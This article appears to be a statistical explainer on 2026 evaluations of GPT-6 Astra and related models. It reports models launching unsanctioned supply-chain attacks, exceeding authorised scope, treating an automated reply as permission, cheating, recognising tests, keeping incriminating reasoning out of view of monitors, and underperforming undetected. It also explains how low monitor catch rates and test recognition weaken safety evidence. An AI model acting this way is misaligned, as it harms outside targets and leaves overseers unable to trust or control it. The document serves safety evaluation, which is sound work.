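In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how often models attack outside targets without being asked. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated hacking contests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed available. They counted a run as a full attack if the model tried to put malicious code into an open-source project outside the contest. Another language model simulated the tools and the people, so nothing real was at risk. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block such actions, were off.

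GPT-6 Astra attempted the full attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports. Souly and colleagues don't give the totals behind these percentages. They ran each scenario five times and had 100 scenarios, ten of which they also used separately because those had produced the behaviour most often in early tests. This implies 450 to 500 runs per model. (146 out of 500 is exactly 29.2%, but no whole number out of 500 gives 6.3%, so the totals for the two models probably differed.)

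With 450 independent runs each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.292 × 0.708 / 450 + 0.063 × 0.937 / 450) ≈ 0.024

However, five runs of the same scenario are not fully independent. In the worst case, all five always end the same way, so each model effectively has only 90 trials.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 29.2% | 6.3% | 22.9 points |
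| 95% interval, 450 independent runs | 25.0% to 33.4% | 4.1% to 8.5% | 18.1 to 27.7 points |
| 95% interval, 90 independent scenarios | 19.8% to 38.6% | 1.3% to 11.3% | 12.2 to 33.6 points |

Chance can't explain the difference under either assumption. The result for GPT-5.5 is less certain because it comes from a smaller set of scenarios. If that set had 50 runs, finding no attacks would rule out, with 95% confidence, only attack rates above about 6%.

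The wording of the task mattered even more than the choice of model. On the ten selected scenarios, Astra carried out the full attack in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 when the task included a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. This drop of 44 percentage points is nearly twice the gap between Astra and Sol, though it might be smaller in scenarios that produce the behaviour less often.

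The 29.2% rate therefore depends on the instructions and scenarios as well as the model. The language model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on what tends to bring out the behaviour, so the rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use. It may also be too low for the scenarios tested, because some runs reached their limit before the model could finish an attack.

### Tests that rank the models in opposite orders

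Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. The company reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and got 73 flags for serious misbehaviour by Sol and 34 by Astra. In other tests, AISI had found that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

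| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated contests | Attempting a full attack on an outside project | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| AISI's cyber capability tests | Attempting to cheat | 12.6% | – |
| OpenAI's scope test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | Serious flags per 10,000 tasks | 13.5 | 6.3 |

Astra's flag rate is 47% of Sol's, with a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 70%. Both comparisons are therefore statistically significant, but they rank the models in opposite orders. Larger samples would make both results more certain but would not resolve the conflict, because the tests measure different things.

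Someone writing a safety case has to decide which test most resembles the setting in question. OpenAI's coding tasks resemble everyday work by its staff, while AISI's contests resemble the conditions of the July attack. The tests may conflict because Astra's training improved its behaviour in situations like those OpenAI tested, but less so in others. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), clarifying which tests it had built after training and warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

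The number of flags also depends on how often the monitor notices misbehaviour, as well as how often it occurs. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 45% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often. Counts from everyday tasks are useful evidence about everyday work, but they can't support a claim about rare and serious actions in other settings. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, goes a little too far by rejecting any general conclusion about alignment from these counts.

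### When a model recognises the test

A test is supposed to show how a model will behave when nobody is testing it. This inference weakens if the model behaves differently in situations it identifies as tests. Let w be the share of test runs in which it does so. Then

measured rate = w · (rate when it identifies a test) + (1 − w) · (rate when it doesn't)

The second rate is usually the one that matters in real use. Suppose a model passes 3,000 runs without a failure, but recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 runs are then evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises 99%, the limit is nearly 10%.

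A model that recognizes a simulation can also look worse than it is, if it considers simulated targets harmless to attack. For example, if Astra judged half its runs to be simulations, AISI's 29.2% attack rate could combine a rate of 50% in those runs with 8.4% in the rest, or 10% in those runs with 48.4% in the rest. More runs would narrow the interval around 29.2% but could not show which combination was true.

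Souly and colleagues treat this as the main limitation of their results. In its written reasoning, Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real, more than Sol or GPT-5.5 did. It sometimes justified attacking by saying they were simulated. The researchers can't say how much of the difference between the models this explains, and they doubt that the stated reason was always the real one. In one case, Astra dismissed a string as fake because it supposedly had 63 characters instead of 64, but the string did have 64.

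In the ten selected scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated that reply as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no person had written it.

OpenAI counts how often a model's reasoning discusses how it will be graded or monitored, and calls such discussion "verbalized metagaming". This measure includes only what the model writes down. AISI's automated tools sometimes missed such statements in Astra's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra could avoid detection when instructed to underperform on a test. An estimate of w based on written reasoning is therefore probably too low.

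Tests with real internet access avoid some of this uncertainty but can do real harm. In July, AISI ran 122 cyber tests on seven models with the internet deliberately enabled. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of the tests. That is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the recorded actions, so the figure isn't a rate for models in general. But the tests do show that the behaviour also occurs outside simulations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also attacked a real company, although they had every reason to think they were in a test.

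### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico, in *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, linked the decision to doubts about whether existing protections would be enough for future models.

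OpenAI used testing better here than in April 2025, when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o without testing for sycophancy. But outsiders can't judge the decision without knowing how many runs OpenAI made, how often the model went outside its scope and what limit the company had set in advance.

The same information matters for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. If a company tests one version after another until one passes, the pass is weaker evidence than it looks, as with repeated candidates in HC-RLHF.

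On 1 December AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. The models had to gain administrative control of the network's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

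These samples are small, but twelve successes in twelve runs still put the success rate above 78% with 95% confidence, and eleven in eleven put it above 76%. The setting is again the larger source of uncertainty. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, no human defenders were watching, and OpenAI's safeguards were disabled. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

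The result still rules out one of the simplest safety arguments for models like these, that they lack offensive cyber capabilities. AISI published a template for this argument in 2024. A developer who could show that a model lacked these capabilities wouldn't need to know how often it attempts an attack, since the attempts would fail. Developers of these models instead have to estimate how often the models attempt attacks in training and how reliably monitors and staff stop those attempts.
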